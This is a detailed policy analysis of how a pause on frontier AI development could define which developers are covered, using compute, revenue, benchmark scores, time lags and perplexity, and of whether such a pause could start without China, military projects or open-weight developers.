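The EU AI Act targets models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that any model above 10^25 FLOP qualifies, but the developer can argue that its model doesn't, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model that does. In effect, the Act contains a legal definition of "at the frontier" that uses compute only as a first filter.

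California's law defines two tiers of developer. A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It becomes a "large frontier developer", with more duties, if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates count, a company can't avoid the revenue threshold by putting its model in a small subsidiary. It also can't avoid the compute threshold by splitting training into stages, because the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's legislature originally based its definition on what a developer had spent on compute, but switched to California's approach before the law's start date of January 2027.

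Anthropic supported both state measures and a third, Illinois's SB 315, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. It later called for federal rules that go beyond transparency and apply to developers that meet the test in the last row of the table. To meet it, a developer has to pass the compute threshold and at least one of the two financial thresholds. The spending threshold matters because a well-funded start-up may train a very strong model before it sells anything. Under California's revenue test, such a company would avoid the heavier duties.

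The two financial tests also differ on which revenue counts. California counts gross revenue of every kind, so a phone maker or a bank that trained a large enough model would qualify even if its revenue came from phones or loans. Anthropic would count only revenue from AI. California's version seems better for a pause here, since a rich company with a new AI division can become dangerous without earning much from AI.

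A developer can easily stay just below a compute line. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 16 trillion tokens then needs 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European line. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would take 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the line, but would make no noticeable difference to what the model can do.

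A more serious weakness is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed for a given level of capability halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train now would take 10^25 in a little over three years, and would drop out of California's definition long before that. The Decoder reports that Anthropic expects the compute needed for dangerous models to fall, and wants the criteria to be reviewed at least once a year and eventually based on capability.

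In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a statute should cover large AI developers as companies rather than cover individual models, much as financial regulation covers banks. In their view, model thresholds go out of date and are difficult to update. They also argue that training compute doesn't capture the software around a model or the computing power that runs it, which are increasingly the source of a system's abilities.

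This argument applies well to a pause. If the duty falls on the company, nobody has to reclassify each new model, and the company can't escape the duty by replacing one big model with several smaller ones. But the drafter still has to specify which companies are covered. A test based on spending would probably identify them better than one based on revenue, though it would still miss a secretive project with no public accounts.

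### What the scores say, and how fast they move

A capability test measures how good a company's models are, which the other tests only approximate. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a natural candidate because the labs cite it. According to Artificial Analysis, version 5.0.1 combines nine evaluations and weights knowledge work, coding, science and general ability at 25% each.

Scores from different versions don't belong in one ranking. Raschka (2026), in *aa intelligence index*, warns that a difference between them may come from the change of tests as well as from the models. On version 5, launched on 28 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had 32 each, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, an article on a Chinese technology news site. Raschka gives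 Mistral Large 4 a score of 26 on the same version a few days later. Suppose that a pause covers every developer within a certain distance of the leader:

| Developer | Score | Within 10 points | Within 15 points | Within 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 58 | In | In | In |
| Moonshot | 46 | Out | In | In |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Out | Out | In |
| Z.ai | 32 | Out | Out | In |
| Mistral | 26 | Out | Out | Out |

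A margin of 12 points includes Moonshot, but a margin of 11 does not. DeepSeek and Z.ai are tied, so any margin includes both or neither. In September, on the version then current, xAI's Grok 4.7 scored about the same as Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a Chinese model with published weights. A drafter could not have included xAI and excluded Xiaomi using a score alone.

The leader can also move the line on its own. By mid-November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 65 and overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. If that score is also on version 5, a 15-point margin now puts the line at 50 instead of 43, and Moonshot is excluded again even though its model hasn't changed. By contrast, if the line were fixed at 50, more and more companies would pass it as the field improved, until "the frontier" included models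 that nobody worried about any more.

Changing the test affects which developers are covered as much as changing the margin does. IT之家 reports that the best open-weight model trailed the leader by 3 points on version 4.3 and by 12 on version 5, because version 5 puts far more weight on private questions and long practical tasks. (The 12-point figure counts Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had promised but not yet published.) A five-point margin would have covered the developer of the best open-weight model under version 4.3 but not under version 5.

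If a contract defined its members by a fixed version of the index, that version would probably be replaced before a six-month pause ended. Version 4.2, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on 4 September, dropped a science test on which models scored too close to the maximum to be told apart, and added private tests to prevent gaming. Version 5 followed less than eight weeks later.

Even on one version of the test, a model's score depends on its effort setting. Opus 5.5 scores 23 points higher at its highest setting than at its lowest, at about ten times the cost per task. At the lowest setting it would score about 35, within a few points of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. The agreement would have to specify the highest setting, or a company could lower its model's score by submitting it at a low one.

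Other rankings produce a different pool of developers. Arena, a site where users compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one, had models from three developers in the top ten of its overall ranking for 16–22 November. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists six from Anthropic, three from Google and one from Meta. OpenAI had none, so a test of "a model in Arena's top ten" would wrongly excuse it from a pause. In Arena's ranking for front-end web development that week, OpenAI had four models in the top ten, Alibaba had one and Meta had none.

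The differences on the overall ranking are also small. Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,527 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3, in 22nd place, had 1,488. By the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means users would prefer the higher-rated model about 56% of the time. Arena measures which answers people like, and people may not be able to tell which of two strong models could do more harm or more research.

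A sensible capability test would focus on the abilities that motivated the pause, such as automated AI research or cyberattacks, instead of averaging across all abilities. Fewer companies would then count as frontier developers for irrelevant reasons. The test would also be harder to run in public, since the most informative tests are those that developers must not see in advance.

### Months behind the leader

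"Near the frontier" sounds most like a statement about time. A developer is six months behind if its best model today matches the leader's best model from six months ago. Measuring the gap in time is appealing for a pause agreement because a lab that stops worries about how soon another developer could catch up.

The calculation requires a scale that covers both old and new models. IT之家 reports that Artificial Analysis launched one, the Progress Index, with version 5. The index scores the main language models since November 2022 on a single continuous scale, using an approach modelled on that of the research group Epoch AI's own index.

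The cut-off would largely determine which countries the developers in the pool come from. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei thinks that the leading American labs are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six months to a year. If he is right, the pool would be largely American with a cut-off of about four months, but would usually include Chinese developers too with a cut-off of twelve.

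A month's lag means a larger gap in ability when AI is improving faster, though. Business Standard reports that METR found Anthropic's systems were getting better at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the whole frontier sped up like that, a developer six months behind would be about twice as far behind in ability as before. A cut-off set in months would then include companies whose models were much weaker than the leader's.

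The test also stops working during a pause. Suppose the agreement covers every company within nine months of the leader. The leader scores 60 and a rival scores 54, which the leader reached six months ago. Both companies then stop for six months. Neither model has changed, but it is now twelve months since the leader reached 54, so the rival is no longer covered and can resume. To avoid this, the parties could measure every company's position on the day the pause begins and keep those positions until it ends. They could instead count months of progress at the normal pace, but then someone would have to decide what that pace would have been.

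### Perplexity as a common yardstick

Log-perplexity, the measure Pachocki proposed on 22 November, might avoid the problem of changing tests. In OpenAI's experience, models gain new abilities as their log-perplexity falls, while ordinary benchmarks stop being useful and have to be replaced. Pachocki wanted the measure for setting limits, but it could also be used to decide which developers count as being at the frontier.

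To calculate log-perplexity, a tester gives the model a text that was not in its training data, records the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities. If the logarithm is natural, perplexity is *e* raised to that average, which is the number of equally likely options that would leave the model just as uncertain. GPT-3.5's log-perplexity of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7. Pachocki says OpenAI's model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at 0.76, which corresponds to about 2.1. His window of 0.68 to 0.70 corresponds to about 2.

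The values are this low partly because the text is computer code, which is more predictable than ordinary prose. Pachocki reported results on OpenAI's internal codebase because the company relies on those numbers most. He conceded that the choice of text affects the result, and that because of what GPT-2 and GPT-3 were trained on, how well these much older models predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities.

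Microsoft has shown that comparison across companies is possible. Mowshowitz reports that, with OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text and got 0.819. Microsoft would therefore be in a pool of developers at or below 0.82, but not if the cutoff were 0.80.

But Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called this a special case. Microsoft had access to OpenAI's test text and used the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. With different tokenizers, one company's might cut a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens and its model might average a loss of 0.8 per token, while another's cuts the passage into 200 tokens and its model averages 1.0. The second model looks worse, but both have a total loss of 200, so they predict the passage equally well. Suleyman suggested reporting bits per byte, which converts the total loss to bits and divides it by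 the length of the text in bytes. Both models would then get about 0.29.

Bits per byte fixes the tokenizer problem, but scores still depend on the choice of text. Each lab would do well on text that resembles its own training data. If every lab used the same test text, somebody would have to keep it out of their training data, or a company could improve its score without improving its model. A company that wanted to stay out of the pool could also report a worse score than its best model could get. Outsiders could not catch that without access to the base model, which companies don't usually publish.

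Pachocki acknowledged two further problems. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about, so nobody can infer from a given value what the model can do. And nobody knows the lowest value that a perfect model could reach, since some text is unpredictable. As models approach this floor, he wrote, small improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. The step from 0.70 to 0.68 could therefore matter much more than the step from 0.99 to 0.97, and a drafter can't know in advance whether it will.

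Google DeepMind researchers have objected that a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Perplexity depends on how confident a model is in the right answers as well as how often it chooses them. On a test with two possible answers to each question, a model that gave the right answer a probability of 0.6 every time would always favour it and have a log-perplexity of 0.51. A model that gave the right answer 0.99 on nine questions out of ten and 0.4 on the tenth would get a tenth of the questions wrong, but its log-perplexity would be only 0.10.

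The most damaging objection to using perplexity to decide membership comes from OpenAI's own figures. Mowshowitz points out that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released nearly three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the shift to step-by-step reasoning, which perplexity hardly measures. By this test, a developer with a GPT-4-level base model would have looked as close to the frontier in late 2025 as OpenAI. A company could also avoid being counted as a frontier developer by leaving its base model alone and spending its money on the later stages of training.

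Pretraining has since begun to improve quickly again, so perplexity may be more informative now than it was in 2025. It seems best suited to tracking one company's progress over time, and Mowshowitz would like every lab to publish that record first. Anthropic had not published comparable figures when he wrote, and he thought securities law might prevent it from publishing them before mid-December, when restrictions following its share offering end. Until it does, the test can't classify Anthropic, even though the company is at the top of the Artificial Analysis index.

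The proposal is also unfinished. PYMNTS notes that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date. His example of what developers should achieve before passing a limit was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. But he did not choose a milestone, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that the proposal does not specify how to measure one.

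### Models that nobody outside has tested

Public rankings all leave out unreleased models, which may be the ones that matter most. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's perplexity chart includes an internal model well ahead of GPT-6.2. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had helped to develop a new algorithm bearing on lattice-based cryptography, which underpins two major standards for protecting data against quantum computers. Business Standard notes that the method poses no practical threat to current systems, but the models did serious research before any outsider could have ranked them.

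A company can also fall in the public rankings while its real position improves. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it is better at detecting misuse. If the hold lasts, rivals may overtake Anthropic's published scores while Anthropic uses stronger models internally. A pause agreement that relied on public scores might eventually classify Anthropic as a follower, and it would reward other companies that kept their models secret for worse reasons.

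This matters especially when a pause is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. A lab can use a model to build its successor without releasing the model, and releasing it doesn't help with that work. The relevant frontier for such a pause is therefore the best model a company runs on its own computers, whether or not customers can use it.

California's definition works better here than a leaderboard because it applies as soon as a company starts training a large enough model. But it shows only that a large model exists or is being trained. To find out how capable the model is, an independent evaluator has to test it inside the company. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September could do this if they had access to every internal model and used the same tests at every company. They would also need to share enough of the results to show how the companies compare, and competitors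 would badly want that information.

A workable pool would probably start with a list of developers agreed at signing, and use compute and research spending to identify newcomers who must submit to testing. An evaluator would then decide whether a newcomer's best internal model is close enough to the frontier to count. The evaluator would have to use some judgement, but so would anyone setting the cutoff by a margin on a leaderboard. Someone has to choose the leaderboard's tests and weights, and the people who do so never agreed to decide who has to stop training.

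## Can a pause begin without China and state-run projects?

Even if an evaluator concludes that Moonshot is at the frontier, nobody can make the company sign an American agreement or let the evaluator in. Anthropic's June text called for labs "in multiple countries" to stop under the same conditions. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, points out that the text never mentions China when it discusses how to manage self-improving AI, and argues that a global pause cannot be achieved without Beijing. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, takes the June text to imply that both the United States and China would have to take part.

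But a pause could begin in one country and spread. People disagree about how much time the first country can gain by itself and whether that is enough to be worthwhile.

### Three plans

The least demanding plan is for the leading American labs to stop together for as long as they are jointly ahead of everyone else. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, treats this as a fallback in his essay *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", the view that companies and countries should stop building superintelligence whatever their rivals do. According to a critical reply by Mowshowitz, Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so people should campaign for it but also prepare for failure. In that case, he would want the leading labs to be ones that take alignment seriously, because they could make their models safe enough to help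 with later, harder alignment research, which a lab that had quit the race could not do.

Alexander estimated that a very good version of the fallback would have a better than 90% chance of working. This was a rough judgement, based on his overall estimate of a 25% chance of disaster and an assumption that a world with such a good plan would face a little less than half that risk. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that it was "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. They mainly disagree about how hard alignment is, which estimating the lead will not settle.

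Amodei would start with companies in democratic countries and have their governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones later, although he says the steps need not happen strictly in order. These companies can work under compatible laws and give the same evaluators access. He believes they could slow down together without giving up the American lead, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. His second essay describes the last step as seeking coordination with China on safety while keeping the limits on chip exports.

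Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so China would probably have to slow down too. Lifland would still pause AI research and development as soon as possible, without waiting for China to agree, partly to show Beijing that the United States is serious. He would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the American side resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down by other means.

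Lifland's pause can therefore start without China, but how long it lasts depends on China. All three plans allow American labs to pause first, and they differ mostly in how long they require the labs to pause.

### How large is the lead?

Amodei estimates that American developers are seldom more than six months to a year ahead of Chinese ones. In earlier written answers to Congress, his company, Anthropic (2025), said that DeepSeek's R1 model had temporarily cut the lead from 18 months to six, and that an updated version released in May 2025 was about six months behind. The lead also depended on the subject, since R1 was competitive with American models in mathematics but lagged in scientific understanding.

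Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in April 2026 that the best Chinese models trailed by "several months or more", and that American models were clearly ahead on benchmarks ranging from mathematics to long tasks carried out by AI agents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

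Independent scores don't settle the matter either. On the Artificial Analysis index, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model quadrupled in October because the test changed. If Chinese developers are weaker on the private questions and long practical tasks that now count for more, their good results on public mathematics tests are weak evidence of how soon they could automate AI research, and the gap that matters for a pause may be wider than the older version of the index showed. A gap in points also doesn't convert directly into months of lead.

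In its paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic claims that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power but says Chinese labs are "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models. The company is arguing for stricter chip controls, so it has a reason to stress how close the Chinese labs are. Most of these estimates fall between six and twelve months, but it would be reckless to plan a pause around any single number in that range.

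The pausing labs also need a lead over any American lab that doesn't pause. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google stopped while another American lab two months behind them carried on, their lead would be two months, however far behind China was. The leading American labs are usually only a few months apart, so one American hold-out could end the pause before any Chinese lab caught up.

### How long could the leaders stop?

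Suppose the pausing group leads the nearest outsider by *L* months and wants to keep a lead of at least *s* months. If the outsider advances at *r* times the normal pace, it closes the gap by *r* months for every month of the pause. The gap can shrink by *L* − *s* months, so the pause can last (*L* − *s*)/*r* months.

With a lead of nine months and a reserve of three, the pause lasts six months if outsiders keep up the normal pace, and twelve if they manage half of it. The reserve gives the group time to restart its work and some protection if it has misjudged the lead. The table shows how long a pause could last with a reserve of three months:

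| Lead at the start | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 9 months | 12 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 12 months | 18 months | 9 months | 6 months |

Mistakes use up the reserve quickly. If the group plans a six-month pause around a nine-month lead and the lead is really six months, it has no lead left when the pause ends. The same happens if the lead is nine months but outsiders advance at one and a half times the normal pace.

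On these figures, Amodei's extra year or two looks difficult to achieve. If outsiders kept to their normal pace, a one-year pause would use up a twelve-month lead and leave no reserve. If the lead were nine months, with three of them held in reserve, outsiders would have to slow to half their normal pace for a one-year pause and to a quarter for a two-year pause. A three-year pause, which is short by Lifland's standards, would require them to slow to a sixth. Chip limits would have to be extraordinarily effective to slow them that much without China's agreement.

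Slowing down can delay the group's new capabilities for longer than stopping if outsiders also advance more slowly than normal. When the group continues at a fraction *g* of the normal pace, the gap closes by only *r* − *g* months each month, so the slowdown can last (*L* − *s*)/(*r* − *g*) months. With the nine-month lead and outsiders at half pace, a complete stop can last twelve months and delays each new capability by twelve months. At a quarter of the normal pace, the group can continue for 24 months and makes six months' progress in that time, so each new capability arrives 18 months later than it otherwise would. If outsiders advance at the full normal pace, both methods delay new capabilities by six months.

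Lifland has also estimated how much delay Amodei's proposals would cause. If the 60-to-90-day wait before labs use a new model in AI research began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, his group's model predicts that AI would fully automate AI research about two months later than otherwise, and nearly all white-collar work about 3.5 to 5 months later. Anthropic's own six-week delay of pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. These estimates are medians from wide distributions, and Lifland suspects that the two-to-three-day figure is a little low.

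A nine-month lead could cover Amodei's waiting period even if China did nothing, but a six-month lead with a three-month reserve would not quite cover the longer delay. Amodei can leave China until later because his first measures take only a few months, though they also gain much less time than the year or two he hopes for.

### What makes the outsiders faster or slower

Chips are the most obvious influence on *r*, since a developer with fewer chips can do fewer experiments and smaller training runs. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports an estimate, cited by Anthropic, that the Chinese chip maker Huawei would have 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But that estimate compares two chip makers rather than the two countries' labs. Chinese developers also smuggle chips and rent American ones in foreign data centres,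 and any chips that reach them during a pause shorten it.

Chinese labs also learn from released models. In a distillation attack, a developer collects large numbers of answers from a rival's model and trains its own model to imitate them. The Decoder reports that Chinese labs have used thousands of fake accounts to do this. The practice makes their position harder to judge, because a lab that came within six months of the leader by copying may not be able to progress as fast on its own.

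One of the better arguments for the joint-lead plan is that a paused group releases nothing new to imitate, so *r* should fall as the outsiders get closer to the last model they can copy. If half of an outsider's progress comes from imitation, its pace will halve once it has nothing left to copy, and each remaining month of the lead will last two months. Nobody has published a good estimate of the true share, and a group that relied on a guess could find out too late that the outsiders were making most of their progress on their own.

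Stolen weights reduce the lead all at once. If the lead is nine months and outsiders continue at the normal pace, two months of pause reduce it to seven. If thieves then take a model that advances their lab by four months, only the three-month reserve is left and the pause has to end after two months instead of six. The thieves may then improve the model further. *We're not ready* warned that later training could make a stolen and widely available model more dangerous without an expensive new training run. Using the pause to improve security would protect the lead that makes the pause possible. Clark (2025), testifying for Anthropic, asked Congress to restrict exports of certain model weights as well as chips, but export rules don't prevent theft.

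Outsiders could also advance faster than normal. Following is often easier than leading because the leader has already shown which methods work. And if AI begins to do much of the research, a lab that reaches the leaders' present level will get the same help from AI that the leaders had. *r* could then rise above 1 late in the pause, when the group has little of its lead left.

### Military and state-run projects

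Secrecy is the first difficulty with state projects. According to Goldstein, Anthropic conceded in its June text that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". The Fudan researchers add that state research is hard for outsiders to monitor and that American labs increasingly work in classified settings. In May 2026, the US Department of Defense announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to put their AI on its classified military networks. Running a finished model on these networks doesn't break a pause on training. But if the military or a contractor trained a stronger model there, an auditor without clearance could not see it.

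A second problem is that a promise between companies cannot cover military projects. A company can only promise to stop its own work, and a general or the head of a government laboratory cannot bind the state. If the United States government continued a secret project with its own staff, every American company could keep its promise and the country would still be racing. Only an agreement between governments, or a law that also covers the government's own work, could include such projects.

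Governments can also overrule companies that have signed. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using two of its models, and Fudan University reports that Anthropic responded by withdrawing the models from every customer. Earlier that year, after the company refused to drop its limits on military use, the president told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic said in court that this could cost it billions of dollars in revenue.

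Neither episode involved an order to train a model. But a government with this much power over a lab could make it very hard for the lab to keep a promise to stop, particularly if officials thought China was continuing. Anthropic describes Chinese labs as under the jurisdiction and control of the Communist Party, so a promise from DeepSeek or Moonshot would last only as long as Beijing wanted. This is an argument for including both governments in the agreement, even if the labs stop first.

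The US and Chinese armed forces both have reasons to continue. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

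### What Washington and Beijing have done

Before his September summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But on the same day, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that officials from the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue.

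The summit produced a standing "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what information the two sides would share.

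Trump then rejected slowing down, telling reporters on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports. He said that those who wanted brakes were trying to stop American progress, and that a country in the lead should not open its technology to its rival. Two days later, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the dialogue an "important pathway" and said that China was ready to continue it. Guo also wanted the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, but he did not offer to slow Chinese development.

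In November, the American position softened slightly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the 10th that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the 19th, and the next day Trump announced they would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China, but reports that he gave no details or dates.

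Bessent said that the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, although VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included this. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only that Xi wanted the countries to work together to keep AI under human control. Even in Bessent's version, the understanding covers only how armies use AI, so both countries could honour it while training ever stronger models.

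Frudd quotes Bessent as saying that the United States "must stay ahead" because attacks come from Chinese models and American labs at the frontier provide the best defence. This is a reasonable objection to an open-ended unilateral pause, but it is weaker against one that ends with a three-month reserve, since the American labs would still have the strongest models throughout.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government had proposed a joint halt by early December. According to VOA, McGuire thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can bear. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

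### A Chinese veto or a pointless pause?

If China must take part from the first day, Beijing can prevent the pause by doing nothing. It could also ask for concessions in return for signing, such as an end to chip restrictions. Given what both governments have said since September, the requirement would probably mean no pause for the foreseeable future. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists both "China would never do it" and "America would never do it" among the most common criticisms of the AI Futures Project's plan for an international slowdown. Trump's statements make the second criticism at least as plausible as the first.

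China might eventually agree to a pause. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary dialogue, the supporter of a pause argues that China is losing the race and so has more reason than America to stop it. Goldstein thinks China's interest in safeguards is largely an attempt to reduce the American advantage. Both could be right, because a country that wants to reduce its rival's advantage might well sign an agreement that stops both of them, provided it could not do better by waiting.

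A unilateral American pause would give China a reason to wait. If China stopped on the first day, it would stay nine months behind the United States, but if it continued at its normal pace and signed six months later, it would stay three months behind. An early pause might show Beijing that America is serious, as Lifland hopes, but Beijing would still gain by negotiating slowly.

A pause without China could still be useful. Six months would be long enough to improve security, study existing models and negotiate with Beijing, though not for the kind of alignment research that Lifland thinks necessary. But pausing too early could do harm, because a lab that has used up six months of a nine-month lead has less room to be careful when its models become truly dangerous.

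The two claims are therefore about pauses of different lengths. China's absence doesn't rule out a pause of a few months, but no plausible American lead would last through one of several years. An agreement could require China's participation to extend the pause but not to start it. The American labs would stop for a fixed period of, say, six months, and would extend the pause only if China had joined and both sides could verify that the other had stopped.

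A fixed end date would also limit what China could gain by delay, but only if Beijing believed the American labs would resume. The labs could make waiting less attractive by ending the pause early if Chinese progress exceeded an agreed rate. They would need to measure that progress as it happened, including in projects that publish nothing, which may be harder than negotiating the end date.

According to Astral Codex Ten, David Krueger, who gave the keynote at a round of pause protests, proposes a similar order. Company leaders would agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, then everyone else. The supporter in the dialogue suggests that the two governments could also agree in advance on what red line would start a joint pause and what safety conditions would end it. Neither side would have to stop anything when it signed, so China could not improve its position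 by signing late.

Even the modest incident channel could help with this. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist quoted by VOA, says both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other about them, and probably assign technical staff to the work. A joint red line would need much the same things, plus inspections that could reach military projects, which neither government has offered.

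## Does a pause need open-weight and smaller developers?

Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, the Chinese developers closest to the frontier, usually publish their models' weights. Even if Beijing let all three join a pause, they could not take back weights they had already published, because anyone can keep a copy and run the model where nobody can monitor it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that a developer that publishes weights permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, control who uses the model, improve its safeguards or withdraw it.

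Anyone with enough chips can also continue training a published model. Most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came after pretraining, so people who could never afford to train a model from scratch may still be able to improve a published one a lot. A closed lab that joins a pause stops all further training of its models unless somebody steals them, whereas an open-weight developer can stop only its own work and can't make commitments for users it doesn't know.

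Some companies release both open-weight and closed models. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Google published those of Gemma 4 in April 2026, but both companies kept their strongest models closed. A rule about open weights therefore has to apply to releases, regardless of which company makes them.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI estimates that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed one. For each day in that period, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on its capabilities index and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. A closed model was not significantly better if the open-weight model outscored it in at least 5% of the simulations Epoch AI used to estimate the uncertainty.

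That test is generous because it counts an open-weight model as having caught up even if it scores slightly lower than the closed model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. If the open-weight model has to score higher, the average lag rises to six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

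Epoch AI gives two reasons why even this may understate the lag. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones. The index also leaves out unreleased closed models. But an open-weight developer may have a better model in preparation too.

AISI tested two Chinese models on hacking and found a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. It first gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from those a novice with some technical background could do to those that normally take ten years' experience. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model five months older.

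A harder test required the models to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The networks also had no active defenders. AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

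Closed models made a large jump in April, before GLM-5.2 came out, and AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will make a similar jump. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer figure, from October 2026, which puts open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones on an index of cyber abilities, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model.

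By Epoch AI's generous test, the best open-weight models are about as close to the leader as its American rivals are. If the pausing labs want to keep a three-month reserve, as in the earlier calculations for China, these lags leave very little time:

| Measurement | Lag | Longest pause, outsiders at normal pace | Longest pause, outsiders at half pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, early 2026 | 4 months | 1 month | 2 months |
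| The same, by the stricter test | 6 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months | 1 month | 2 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months | Almost 4 months | Almost 8 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index, October 2026 | 6–7 months | 3–4 months | 6–8 months |

None of these lags is long enough for the leading labs to pause for six months while open-weight developers continue at their normal pace. An open-weight developer that catches up also undermines the pause more than a closed one would, because everyone who downloads its model immediately catches up too. The paused labs could resume work and build a new lead, but they could not recall the published model.

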